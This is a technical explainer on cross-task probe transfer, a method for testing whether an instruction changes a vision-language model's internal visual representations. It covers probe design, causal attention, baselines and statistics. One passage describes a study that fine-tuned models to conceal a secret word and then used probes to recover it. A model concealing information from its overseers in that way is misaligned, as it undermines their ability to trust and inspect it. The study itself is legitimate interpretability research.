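# Cross-task probe transfer: testing whether an instruction changes a model's visual representations

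## What the test is and what it is meant to show

Cross-task probe transfer tests whether an instruction changes how a neural network represents an image. Suppose a model receives pictures of coloured shapes, each with the instruction to focus on colour. A researcher records the model's internal activations and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to identify from them which of six colours an object has. The probe is right 95% of the time on pictures it was not trained on. The researcher then changes only the instruction, telling the model to focus on shape, and the same probe's accuracy on the same pictures falls to 70%.

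Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, gave two models the same pictures with a request to focus on either colour or shape. They wanted to know whether the text rewrites the visual information in such a model or only draws on a fixed store of it. A fall like the invented one from 95% to 70% may be evidence of rewriting, but "rewriting" covers several different things, some of which have little to do with colour.

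### From picture to activations

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) describes the usual design, which has three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into small squares, called patches, and computes a list of numbers for each. A projector converts each list to the length that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted lists as a series of positions in its input, alongside the positions that hold the instruction's words. A position that holds an image patch is called a visual token.

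In Google's Gemma 3, for example, the encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring ones to produce 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token covers a block of 56 by 56 pixels. In the four-billion-parameter version, the tokens then pass through 34 layers of the language model.

A layer is one round of computation that takes the list of numbers at each position, computes an update that can draw on other positions, and adds the update to the list. The resulting list is the activation at that layer and position. It has a fixed length, often a few thousand numbers, so we can treat it as a point or an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Because each layer adds its update to the existing list, the final list at a position is the starting list plus all the updates.

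Because of this additive structure, "the instruction changed the visual representation" can be taken literally. In the design above, the encoder never receives the text, so a visual token enters the language model with the same values whatever the instruction. The language model's layers add any later difference, although in some models the order of the input prevents the instruction from affecting the visual tokens at all.

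The researcher has to choose where to read the model's representations, such as at the visual tokens that cover the object or at the last token of the prompt, from which the model starts its answer. Results can differ completely between these positions, and also between layers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about how a network represents a property is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location, the exact definition of the property and the dataset. The claim "The instruction changed how the model represents colour" identifies the property only loosely and doesn't specify the model, location or dataset.

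### The probe and the transfer drop

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. Write *x* for an activation. A linear probe consists of a list of weights *w*, as long as *x*, and a single number *b*. It computes the score

*w* · *x* + *b*,

which means: multiply each number in *x* by its weight, add up the products, then add *b*. With two colours, a positive score might stand for red and a negative one for blue. The activations that score exactly zero form a flat boundary between the two. With more than two colours, each colour has its own weights and its own *b*, and the colour with the largest score is the probe's answer.

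Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used probes of this form on image classifiers, adding a step that converts the scores to probabilities without changing their order. They compared probes to thermometers. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, never the model, so the probe does not change what it measures.

The probe is linear because a more flexible classifier might compute the colour from scattered clues in the activation, and its success would then be evidence about the classifier more than about the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports this as a common argument for simple probes, though he also cites researchers who prefer the most powerful probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information is there. For a transfer test, a linear probe has the practical advantage that one can write down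 exactly what has to change for its output to change.

Call the instruction under which the probe is trained the source instruction, A, and the one under which it is tested the test instruction, B. Three quantities follow:

- Same-instruction accuracy is the probe's accuracy on held-out images under A.
- Transfer accuracy is the accuracy of the unchanged probe on held-out images under B.
- The transfer drop is same-instruction accuracy minus transfer accuracy.

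In the opening example, the probe's accuracy is 95% within the training condition and 70% across conditions, a drop of 25 percentage points. Interpreting the drop requires both accuracies. Guessing among six equally common colours would give about 17%, so a probe at 70% still reads a good deal of colour under the shape instruction. A probe that reached only 40% under A could not have lost 25 points without falling to near chance. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, a review of the same test in brain imaging, describe accuracy within a condition as a "soft ceiling" on the accuracy to expect across conditions. They also recommend training on each condition in turn and reporting both results, since the two can differ and a researcher could otherwise pick the more convenient one.

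### The inference, step by step

Hebart, Bankson and colleagues (2018), in *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans*, state the reasoning outright. They recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 17 people who judged pictures of objects under four tasks, one of them about colour. If a classifier recognises the objects less well across tasks than within a task, they argue, it cannot be relying on the same source of information in both cases, so the patterns must differ in kind. (They found no such fall.) Carried over to a vision-language model, the argument runs:

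1. The images are the same under both instructions.
2. The probe is the same.
3. Only the instruction is new.
4. The probe's accuracy is lower.
5. Therefore the instruction changed how the model represents the property.

The first step assumes that the researcher has held the visual input fixed. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), a study of models that control robots, does this cleanly. It uses 256 scenes and 515 instructions, and all the instructions for a scene share one starting observation. Any difference between two activations for the same scene can then come only from the language. But a request about colour and a request about shape differ in what they ask for and also in their wording and the answers they call for.

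Using the same probe buys a small piece of certainty. With *w* and *b* fixed, the change in a two-colour probe's score for one image is

*w* · (*x*_B − *x*_A),

where *x*_A and *x*_B are the activations for that image under the two instructions. If the score has moved, the activation has moved. The assumption is that the researcher reads the same layer and the same position both times and prepares the numbers in the same way. Rescaling the activations separately for each instruction would amount to using a different probe.

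The drop in accuracy can be attributed to the change of instruction only if it is larger than both the drop chance would produce in a limited set of test images and the paraphrase baseline. The paraphrase baseline is the transfer drop between two wordings of the same instruction. If rewording the colour request already lowers accuracy by 20 points, a 25-point drop leaves only five points that the switch from colour to shape might explain.

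The test also assumes that the probe was reading colour to begin with, and not something correlated with colour. High accuracy under the instruction the probe was trained on supports this assumption less than it seems to. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated a network with random weights and found that a linear readout recovered the hidden variables behind its inputs almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide, even though the network had learned nothing. Testing a probe under a second condition is one of the stricter checks they propose, so a transfer test is in that respect better than reporting accuracy alone.

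The conclusion is the riskiest step, because a drop in accuracy guarantees that some activations changed but not that the change concerns colour. That conclusion assumes that nothing else could have pushed the scores to the wrong side of a boundary. Known alternatives are a probe that has learned the wording or the answer, a shifted decision boundary, changed norms (the lengths of the activation vectors), or a weaker signal. In *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, Taylor and Xu (2024) scanned 13 people who saw the same kinds of pictures under two tasks, and found a drop in several brain regions. They treated the drop only as "an indirect and imperfect measure" of the effect they were looking for, and added a second analysis that tested for it directly.

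### Four things "the representation changed" can mean

The weakest claim is that the activations differ at all, meaning that *x*_B is not equal to *x*_A for at least some images. A transfer drop on identical images proves this. The claim is of little interest because, wherever text can affect the activations, adding a comma to the instruction will usually change them too.

A more specific claim is that every image's activation moves by the same vector *m*, so that *x*_B = *x*_A + *m*. This is called a mean shift. The difference between the activations of a red square and a blue square is then the same under the colour and shape instructions, because *m* cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other. The layers might add such a vector simply because the current question is about shape. It would be odd to call that a new way of representing colour, but it can lower transfer accuracy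 by itself.

Researchers who report a drop in probe accuracy more often mean a third claim, that the property now lies along another direction. Under each instruction, a class direction in activation space separates red from blue. If this direction turns when the instruction changes, the old probe measures along a line on which reds and blues now overlap. A new probe trained and tested under B could still read the colour as well as before. Taylor and Xu's results suggest that this claim covers two kinds of change. In the object-sensitive regions of the lower visual brain, the drop went with a shift or rotation of the whole arrangement of object categories, which kept the relative distances between them intact. In higher, parietal regions, those distances changed, so the task affected which categories resembled each other.

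Finally, the claim may be that the property can no longer be read, so that even a retrained probe fails. A linear probe measures how well a flat boundary can separate the classes, so its failure does not show that the information is lost. Alain and Bengio point out that a later layer of an image classifier cannot contain more information about the picture than an earlier one, since it is computed from the earlier one alone. Yet in ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, the error of their probes fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, because the information had become easier to separate with a flat boundary.

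A probe's result also depends on how the property is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached 99% accuracy at telling "my piece" from "your piece", but only 62% to 75% at telling black pieces from white ones. The lower result alone could have suggested that the model did not represent the board linearly. Similarly, in brain imaging, Dalski, Kovács and Ambrus (2022), in *No semantic information is necessary to evoke general neural signatures*, note that decoding at chance does not rule out a difference in processing, because noise, the choice of classifier and the reach of the sensors all affect the result.

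These four claims do not cover every case. Song and colleagues computed a direction for each colour and each shape from 1,000 images shown without any text, then measured how far activations extended along those directions under each instruction. The colour instruction raised the reading along each object's own colour, with little effect on its shape, and the shape instruction did the reverse. The activations therefore changed, but not by the same shift for every object, since a red object moved towards red and a blue one towards blue. The property could still be read along the original directions, and the instruction had strengthened the signal for one attribute. Hebart and colleagues found something similar in the human brain. The kind of task affected how strongly the signals distinguished objects, but they detected no change in the patterns that distinguished them.

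### Where the test comes from

The probe and the transfer come from different fields. Belinkov traces probing in language research to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Others soon applied the idea to the hidden states of translation systems, and Alain and Bengio proposed it for vision. Probing was attractive because nobody knew what these lists of numbers held, and a classifier could quickly test for one property at a time. Researchers often took low accuracy to mean that the property was absent or unusable. Belinkov's main criticism is that the method finds correlations, so a probe can detect a property that plays no part in what the model does.

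Training a classifier in one condition and testing it in another developed as a method in brain imaging, where it is also called cross-decoding. Kaplan and colleagues describe an early example that is close to the colour-and-shape case. Kamitani and Tong (2005) trained a classifier on brain activity from people looking at lines tilted one way or the other. They then showed people both sets of lines overlaid and asked them to attend to one. The classifier identified the attended set.

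Kaplan and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to find what two conditions have in common, such as a pattern for "apple" that appears whether a person sees the fruit or touches it. They are more cautious about interpreting failed transfer. One team could classify rock, paper, scissors gestures from a region of parietal cortex, both when people made the gestures and when they watched them, but a classifier trained on one condition did not work on the other. Kaplan and colleagues say that this "opens the possibility" of separate patterns, and mention that a later study, which selected brain locations differently, did find transfer in the same area. Treating a drop in transfer as proof of change uses the method to find a difference instead, and relies on the result that its early users trusted less.

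Language-model researchers now run the test on a large scale. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained a probe on each of 25 reasoning tasks and scored it on every other one. In both models studied, 587 of the 600 pairings scored above chance. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average AUC (the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one) was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. Because the questions change along with the task, a weaker score could come from either change. The vision version of the test looks much more decisive because it can keep the image fixed and vary only the request.

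## Where an instruction can reach the visual activations

When the image comes before the instruction, many vision-language models compute the visual tokens' activations without using the instruction, so the transfer drop at those tokens is zero for every property, layer and probe. Whether a drop can occur therefore depends on the order of the prompt and on where the probe is applied.

### Causal attention

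Attention is the step in which a position in the language model's input draws on other positions. At each layer, every position computes three lists of numbers from its activation: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, the layer does the following:

1. It multiplies the query at *i* with the key at each position *j*, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is a score for how much *j* matters to *i*.
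2. It replaces the score with minus infinity wherever *j* comes after *i*. This is the causal mask.
3. It converts the scores to weights that add up to one. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly zero.
4. It adds up the values at all positions, each multiplied by its weight.

The layer adds the result to the activation at *i*, then applies a computation that uses only position *i*. So the new activation at *i* depends only on the old activations at positions 1 to *i*.

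Some prompts begin with a system prompt (fixed opening text that tells the model how to behave), followed by the image and then the instruction. In these prompts, every position up to the last visual token holds the same numbers under instructions A and B before the first layer, because the encoder never received the text. If those positions agree at one layer, they also agree at the next, because the update uses nothing from later positions. Hence *x*_A = *x*_B at every visual token in every layer. The change in the probe's score, *w* · (*x*_B − *x*_A), is therefore zero for each image, so the probe's predictions and accuracy stay the same even if it is badly overfitted.

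The result also holds for some models that depart from this scheme. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, checked the masks in the models' code and found that Gemma 3 lets the patches of an image attend to one another in both directions. Qwen3-VL feeds the encoder's output into the language model at several depths. Neither feature gives a visual token access to later text. The argument would fail for a language model that let image tokens attend to a later instruction.

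### A built-in check on the pipeline

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, tested the prediction on two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. When they kept each photograph but swapped the request that followed it, the largest change in any visual-token activation was exactly 0.0 at every layer. When they put the request before the image, activations changed by up to 155.7. They also padded the prompts with filler tokens to keep their length constant, because otherwise the hardware may add numbers in a different order, which can produce tiny rounding differences.

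Any transfer experiment can include both halves of this test. If the image comes first and the drop at the visual tokens is not zero, something in the pipeline is wrong. Perhaps the chat template has moved the text in front of the image, or the two conditions have different system prompts. The code may be reading the wrong positions because left padding has shifted the image, or it may be rescaling the activations separately for each instruction. The two accuracies may also come from different sets of held-out images.

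The other half, with the text first, guards against the opposite mistake. Code that accidentally reads the encoder's output before the language model processes it gives a drop of zero in either order, so it passes the first half.

When the image comes before the instruction, the model can still give different answers to questions about colour and shape, because later positions can take different information from the same visual tokens. Finding zero effect of the instruction on the visual activations in this order therefore does not measure how flexible the model is.

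### Visual tokens after the instruction

When the instruction comes before the image, the visual tokens can attend to it, so probe transfer between tasks can drop. Song and colleagues put their colour and shape requests there. But any other text before the image can also alter the visual tokens, even if it is unrelated to the task.

Abhinandan and colleagues measured how much text changes the visual activations in Qwen3-VL-8B. They computed the cosine between each patch's activation at layer 18 and its activation when the model received the image alone. A cosine of 1 means the two activations point in the same direction. The mean cosine was 0.91 (about 24 degrees) when the question came after the image and 0.86 (about 31 degrees) when it came first. In the patches most affected by putting the question first, the cosine was 0.62 (about 52 degrees).

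The cosine of 0.91 comes from the system prompt, which preceded the image in both orders, so it is consistent with the causal argument. When the researchers moved the image to the start, the cosine was exactly 1.000. The system prompt was two sentences about a helpful assistant chatting with a curious user. It didn't mention the image, but it accounts for most of the change in direction. Putting the question before the image as well added only about seven degrees.

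This is why a transfer test with the instruction first needs an irrelevant prefix as a baseline. The researcher trains the probe under the colour instruction, then tests it both under the shape instruction and under an unrelated sentence in the same place. If accuracy falls just as far with the unrelated sentence, the drop isn't evidence that asking for shape had a specific effect. The sentence should have as many tokens as the instruction it replaces, because a longer prefix moves every visual token to a later position and spreads its attention over more tokens. The paraphrase baseline can't replace this one, because it only measures how much accuracy falls when the same request is reworded.

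In a related control, Song and colleagues found that a probe could identify from the visual tokens which object a preceding question was about. The probe performed at chance when the prefix was empty, only described the objects, or described objects that were absent.

Abhinandan and colleagues tested how much of the movement depends on what the question asks, using a single picture of a living room and two questions, one about the sport on television and one about the cat. With the image first, the visual tokens were identical under both questions. With the question first, the cosine similarity between the two versions fell layer by layer to 0.825. The researchers then subtracted the activations for the image alone to isolate what each question had added. The two additions were 92–96% the same vector, and only about 5% of the change was specific to the question.

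If that holds more widely, it affects which conditions to compare. When both instructions come before the image, the shared addition is present in both *x*_A and *x*_B and cancels, so only the small remainder can cause a drop. Comparing an instruction with no text would include the whole addition, and a researcher could easily mistake the effect of having any question for the effect of a question about colour. However, this result comes from one image, which the researchers offer as an illustration. They also found that a few dimensions with extreme values dominated the raw size of the changes, so a cosine over thousands of dimensions may say little about movement along the one direction that a colour probe uses.

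### Does the content of the prefix matter?

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer evidence that it does. It examines the keys and values that a language model computes at the visual tokens, which are all that later positions receive from the image. A visual token's key determines how much weight the token gets, and its value is what the token passes on. When the image comes before the text, the causal mask makes both independent of the text.

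The researchers then put text in front of the image and measured how well the values in LLaVA-OneVision 7B supported several visual tasks. The relevant prefix was a caption, the name of the object's class, or a sentence giving the time of day and type of road. The controls were a random sentence about croissants and Earl Grey tea and, for some tasks, a prefix with the wrong class or scene. The scores below are out of 100.

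| Task | No prefix | Relevant | Random | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the object that a phrase describes | 64.8 | 65.3 | 64.4 | not tested |
| Matching points between two images | 46.1 | 46.5 | 45.8 | 44.9 |
| Labelling regions, city street by day | 69.7 | 70.4 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| Labelling regions, highway by night | 63.4 | 68.2 | 63.2 | 62.1 |

A relevant prefix helped by less than a point on three of the tasks and by 4.8 points on the night scenes. The random sentence lowered every score slightly, so comparing a relevant prefix with no prefix understates the effect of relevant content. The random sentence is also an imperfect baseline, because it is far longer than some prefixes, such as a class name. The cleanest comparison is between the right and wrong descriptions of a street scene, which use the same sentence with different details. The gap between them is 1.9 points by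 day and 6.1 by night.

The content of the text does change how useful the visual tokens' values are, usually slightly. The scores in this table measure that usefulness under each prefix. Liu and colleagues did not train a probe under one prefix and test it under another, so a class direction could have rotated a long way without changing the scores.

### Reusing image tokens under new text

Companies that serve these models have a practical reason to ask how much the visual tokens depend on the text. An image can take up thousands of positions, and computing their keys and values takes a lot of processing. If a new request begins with the same tokens as an old one, the system can reuse the stored keys and values without any error, for the same reason given in the zero-drop argument. *Visual Cache Reuse for Efficient Multimodal Inference* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the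 stored keys and values are no longer exact if the text before the image has changed, because the visual tokens would have attended to the new text.

*VLCache* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) computed an image's keys and values under one prompt and reused them when the model answered under another, recomputing only a fraction of the visual tokens. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the mean score over 11 benchmarks was 74.48 with everything recomputed, 74.42 with 2.5% recomputed, and 74.04 with nothing recomputed.

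Any visual token can change when the text before it changes, not only 2 or 3% of them. Qin and colleagues recomputed the first few tokens in each image, because an error in an early token spreads to all the later ones. They did not pick out the tokens that changed most. A rival method called CacheBlend does select the tokens whose stored and fresh values differ most, and at a 10% recomputation rate it scored 74.28, against 74.42 for recomputing the first ones.

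These results suggest that the text-dependent part of the visual tokens seldom matters to the answer. A probe could therefore detect a real change that has almost no effect on the model's answer. There were exceptions when nothing was recomputed: the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 74.6 to 68.9 on questions about charts, and Qwen3-VL-8B lost nearly three points on HallusionBench, which tests whether models describe things that are not in the picture.

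### The cost of putting the instruction first

For the visual tokens to depend on the instruction, the instruction must come before the image, and many models handle that order badly. Abhinandan and colleagues compared the two orders on NaturalBench, which groups questions in fours and gives credit only if the model gets all four right. Moving the question in front of the image lowered this score from 35.1% to 27.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 27.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything. Of the five models, only Gemma-3-27B showed no clear difference.

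*Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the question-first order lowered the average score over 12 benchmarks by 2.1 to 6.3 points across the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models tested.

The model often works less well in this order, so part of any transfer drop found here may come from the unfamiliar format. At the least, the researcher should report how well the model itself answers questions about colour and shape in each order.

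There is also a simple workaround, which is to state the instruction both before and after the image. The visual tokens are then the same as with the instruction first, since the second copy comes too late to affect them. This restored Qwen3-VL-8B's NaturalBench score to 35.0%. It worked less well for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose score recovered only to 19.1%.

*Replay Before You Reply* proposes second-look prompting, which repeats the image as well, so that the prompt runs image, question, image, question. The method raised the average score of all 12 models in the study, by up to 1.7 points. It is useful for a probing experiment because a single run contains both conditions. The instruction can affect only the second copy of the image, so the drop at the first copy must be zero.

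However, the second copy can make probe results ambiguous. The same study replaced the copy with blocks that carried no information about the task, such as a plain white image or visual noise, and then cut off the model's direct access to the original image and question while it answered. With the best such block, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 40.9 points above a baseline in which it had only the word "Answer:". The block's positions had evidently stored information from elsewhere in the prompt. So a probe that finds "red" at a visual token after the question may be reading something copied from the first image, or the beginnings of an answer, rather than the patch at that position.

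### The last token

The image usually comes before the instruction, so the last token follows both. It is a convenient place to read activations because the instruction can always affect it. For the same reason, a drop in probe transfer there is weak evidence that the instruction changed the model's visual representations. The activations at the visual tokens are identical under both instructions, so the drop can't come from a change in them.

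Zhang, Qiu and colleagues trained probes at this position to recognise unsafe requests, then replaced the wording of each request with neutral filler or with another request. On public benchmarks, 6.3% to 32.2% of the predictions flipped, while predictions from probes on the visual tokens did not change. Yet the correct labels in these benchmarks depended almost entirely on the image, and retrained probes did about as well without the request. On images new to the probe, including the request never raised the AUC by 0.02 or more. The flips came from activations moving across the probe's threshold, not from the model gaining or losing much relevant information.

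The last token also depends on different parts of the prompt in different orders. Abhinandan and colleagues tested this on 250 yes/no items with an attention knockout. They zeroed the attention weights from the answer position to a chosen stretch of the prompt in all 36 layers.

When the question came last, cutting the link to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, and cutting the link to the image changed nothing. When the question came first, cutting the link to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, and cutting the link to the question had no reliable effect. Cutting a random stretch of text of the same size made almost no difference in either order. The model answered fewer than 60% of these items correctly before any cuts, which left little room for accuracy to fall.

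The knockout removes only the direct link between the image and the last token, so information can still pass through other positions. That probably explains why the direct link seemed unnecessary when the question came last. The question's tokens follow the image, so they can carry information from it to the last token.

A drop in probe accuracy at the last token is evidence about what information has reached that token by the time the model starts to answer. Under a shape instruction, the last token may hold less information about colour because earlier steps did not retrieve it from the visual tokens. This could happen even if the instruction left the visual tokens unchanged.

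### Encoders and connectors that receive the text

So far we have assumed that the instruction enters only at the language model. In some systems it enters earlier, so the visual tokens can differ between instructions even when the image comes before the instruction.

The best-known case is *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023), which feeds the instruction to the Q-Former, a connector between the image encoder and the language model, but not to the encoder itself. Inside the Q-Former, a fixed number of learned vectors attend to both the encoder's output and the instruction's tokens. The Q-Former then passes one output vector for each learned vector to the language model.

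Removing the instruction from the Q-Former lowered accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures, from 70.4% to 63.4% in one version of the model. It lowered another version's accuracy on iVQA, a set of questions about videos, from 52.2% to 36.8%.

A drop at the Q-Former's output can show that the instruction changed the visual input to the language model, which is a stronger result than a drop at the last token. But the Q-Former selects which visual information to pass on, so the drop may mean that it passed on less about colour. Its vectors also don't correspond to patches, so a researcher cannot pick out the ones that cover the red square.

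Newer designs feed the text into the image encoder. *Steerable Visual Representations* (2026) adds layers to every other block of the encoder, and in these layers the image patches attend to the words of a prompt. *iGVLM* (2026) condenses the instruction into a single vector and uses it to rescale and shift the features in every layer of the encoder. With iGVLM, part of any drop in probe transfer would probably come from the rescaling and shifting alone, whether or not the instruction changes how the encoder represents colour.

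The zero-drop check still works in these systems if the researcher moves it to a point before the text enters. In InstructBLIP, that point is the output of the image encoder, where the activations for a given picture must be identical under every instruction.

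## Running the test, with one published experiment in detail

Once a researcher has chosen the prompt order and the position at which to read activations, the test needs little computation. The model processes each image once per instruction, and the rest is fitting and scoring small classifiers. Mistakes are more likely to come from the choice of images and the way the researcher counts the results.

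### Choosing the property and the instructions

The property should vary independently of everything else in the picture. If most of the red objects are squares, a probe can predict colour well from shape, and a shape instruction may then change its accuracy for reasons unrelated to colour. Synthetic pictures avoid this problem. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) drew simple shapes in six colours at four positions, which let them build pairs of images that differ in shape but not in colour or position.

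The test also depends on how hard the property is to classify. If the classes are very easy to tell apart, the instruction can move activations a long way without moving any image across a boundary, so accuracy stays near 100%. If the classes are too hard to tell apart, the probe's accuracy is low to begin with and can't fall much.

Each instruction should be worded identically for every image. Otherwise the wording may correlate with the class, and the probe can predict the label from the text. The two instructions should also request the same form of answer. Salazar and colleagues assembled each prompt from a question and a separate ending, such as a request to answer with a single word, so a researcher can change the question and keep the ending.

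### Splitting by image

Next, the researcher divides the images into a training set, a small validation set for choosing the probe's settings, and a test set. This has to happen before extracting any activations, because each image produces many activations, one for each instruction and, at the visual tokens, one for each patch. If the researcher pools the activations and divides them at random, activations from the same image end up in both the training and test sets, and the probe can succeed by recognising the image.

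Such a leak can distort the transfer drop in either direction. If patches from one image under instruction A are in both the training and test sets, same-instruction accuracy will be too high, which makes the drop too large. If the probe trains on an image under A and is tested on the same image under B, transfer accuracy will be too high and the drop too small. Splitting the data by image, with the same split for every instruction, prevents both errors.

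The probing experiment in *UMM-JEPA* (2026) follows this rule. Its 500 training images and 1,000 validation images come from separate parts of COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and both sets have the same balance of 80 object categories. One probe judges whether two visual tokens belong to the same object, using up to 32 pairs of tokens from each image. Splitting the pairs at random would have put the same objects in both sets. Near-copies, such as two crops of one photograph, also belong together in one set.

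### Training the probes

The researcher trains a separate probe for each layer and each instruction. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a six-colour probe has 24,576 weights, so with a few hundred training images it can fit almost any labelling perfectly. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights. The researcher should choose the strength of the penalty using validation images under the source instruction, without looking at transfer accuracy.

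Many probes also need standardised inputs, in which each dimension has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The means and standard deviations used to standardise them must come from the training activations and stay fixed when the instruction changes. All the probes should have the same number of training images and the same fitting procedure, because otherwise a difference between two probes may only reflect how well each was fitted.

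### Filling the transfer matrix

With two instructions, each layer gives four accuracies. Here is an invented example that extends the one at the start of the report:

| | Tested under colour | Tested under shape |
|---|---|---|
| Trained under colour | 95% | 70% |
| Trained under shape | 88% | 90% |

The diagonal cells hold the same-instruction accuracies, and the other two hold the transfer accuracies. The lower diagonal cell is also the accuracy of the retrained probe for the shape instruction, and it suggests that colour is still easy to read under that instruction.

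In this example the drop is 25 points in one direction and two in the other, so a researcher who tested only one direction would report either a large change or almost none, depending on which they chose. Brain-imaging researchers often find such asymmetries and have no agreed explanation, though Kaplan and colleagues suggest that one condition may have a better signal-to-noise ratio.

Alternatively, the colour instruction may add a strong cue to colour on top of a weaker one present under both instructions. A probe trained under the colour instruction would rely on the strong cue and do badly without it. A probe trained under the shape instruction would have learned only the weaker cue, which works under both instructions. Averaging the two drops into a single 13.5-point figure would hide this difference.

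Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) filled a much larger matrix in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They studied Qwen3-8B, a text model, so the experiment involved no images. They fine-tuned copies of the model to use one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without revealing it, then trained probes to identify the word from a copy's activations.

Each condition combined three things: whether the copy had learned to give hints or to refuse, how much ordinary conversation its training included, and which of four kinds of prompt it received. That makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 conditions. Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes on each condition and tested them on all 16, which gave 256 accuracies for each of the four layers they examined. In the grid of results, each row is a condition used to train the probe and each column is a condition used to test it. Chance is 20%. They found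 strong transfer off the diagonal, where the two conditions differ, and concluded that the trace of the secret word was not tied to one kind of prompt or training.

Within a condition, each secret word comes from a single fine-tuned copy, so a probe might identify the copy rather than the word. Bersia and Gaintseva give this warning about a related set of probes, which scored above 98% in every setting but were trained and tested on the same copies. The warning also applies to 48 of the matrix's 240 off-diagonal cells, which test a probe on the copies it was trained on, but with another kind of prompt. The other 192 cells use new copies, so success there is stronger evidence that the probe identifies the word.

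A vision experiment can use the same layout. With three wordings of the colour request and three of the shape request, the matrix has 36 cells. Six are on the diagonal, 12 test a probe on another wording of the same request, and 18 test it on the other request. Grouping the rows and columns by request puts the 12 cells of the paraphrase baseline next to the 18 that measure the effect of switching tasks.

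### Computing intervals over images

Because the test images are the same under both instructions, the researcher can compare the probe's two answers image by image. Let *p* be the share of images on which the probe is right only under A, and *q* the share on which it is right only under B. The remaining images contribute nothing to the difference, so the transfer drop is *p* − *q*. Its standard error over *n* images is

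√((*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) / *n*),

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side.

Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 87% on 400 images, with *p* = 5% and *q* = 2%. The interval for the drop runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, which excludes zero. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from unrelated sets of images would give an interval from −1.4 to 7.4 points. The paired interval is narrower because pairing removes the variation from some images being harder than others under any instruction.

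When the probe reads visual tokens, the formula doesn't apply, because 20 patches from one image are not 20 independent observations. Researchers usually use a bootstrap instead. They draw images at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original test set, keeping all of an image's patches and both instructions together, and recompute the drop. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

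This kind of interval accounts only for variation in the test images. It doesn't account for variation in the probe, which would have been slightly different with other training images, or in the wording of the requests. A study with one colour request and one shape request tests only one wording per task, no matter how many images it uses.

Rousselet's study of statistics for brain recordings, *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets* (2024), demonstrates a hierarchical bootstrap that accounts for variation between participants as well as between trials. The equivalent in a probing experiment is to resample wordings first and then images, which needs more than two or three wordings per request to work well.

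### Claims about the first layer with a drop

Researchers often want to know where in the network an instruction begins to matter, but the first layer with a significant drop is an unreliable guide. With 32 layers and a 5% false-alarm rate at each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 81% if the layers were independent. Because each layer adds to the output of the one before, the true chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

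Many standard corrections don't solve the problem. Rousselet simulated 20 time points with a real difference only at the last five, much like a network in which an instruction matters only in the late layers. Two popular methods limit overall false alarms when there is no effect anywhere. One controls the false discovery rate (the expected share of false alarms among significant results), and the other tests whole clusters of neighbouring points.

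In his simulation, both methods gave more false alarms among the first 15 points as the real effect at the last five got stronger. With the cluster method, the extra false alarms fell on the point just before the real effect. In a search for the first affected layer, a false alarm there would make the effect seem to start one layer too early.

A correction based on the maximum statistic kept the error rate roughly stable in the same simulation. Applied to layers, it works like this:

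1. For each test image and layer, record 1 if the probe is right only under A, −1 if it is right only under B, and 0 otherwise.
2. At each layer, divide the mean of these values by its standard error.
3. Flip a coin for each image. On heads, reverse the sign of that image's values at every layer, which amounts to swapping its two instructions.
4. Repeat step 2 on the altered data and keep only the largest result from any layer.
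5. Do this a few thousand times. The threshold for every layer is the value that only 5% of these largest results exceed.

Reversing the sign of an image's values at all layers together preserves the dependence between layers. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* did the same with brain recordings, multiplying each participant's whole time course by +1 or −1 in 1,000 random combinations. The researchers then corrected by cluster size, which detects weak, long-lasting effects well but doesn't show when they start. They computed separate bootstrap intervals for the onset times.

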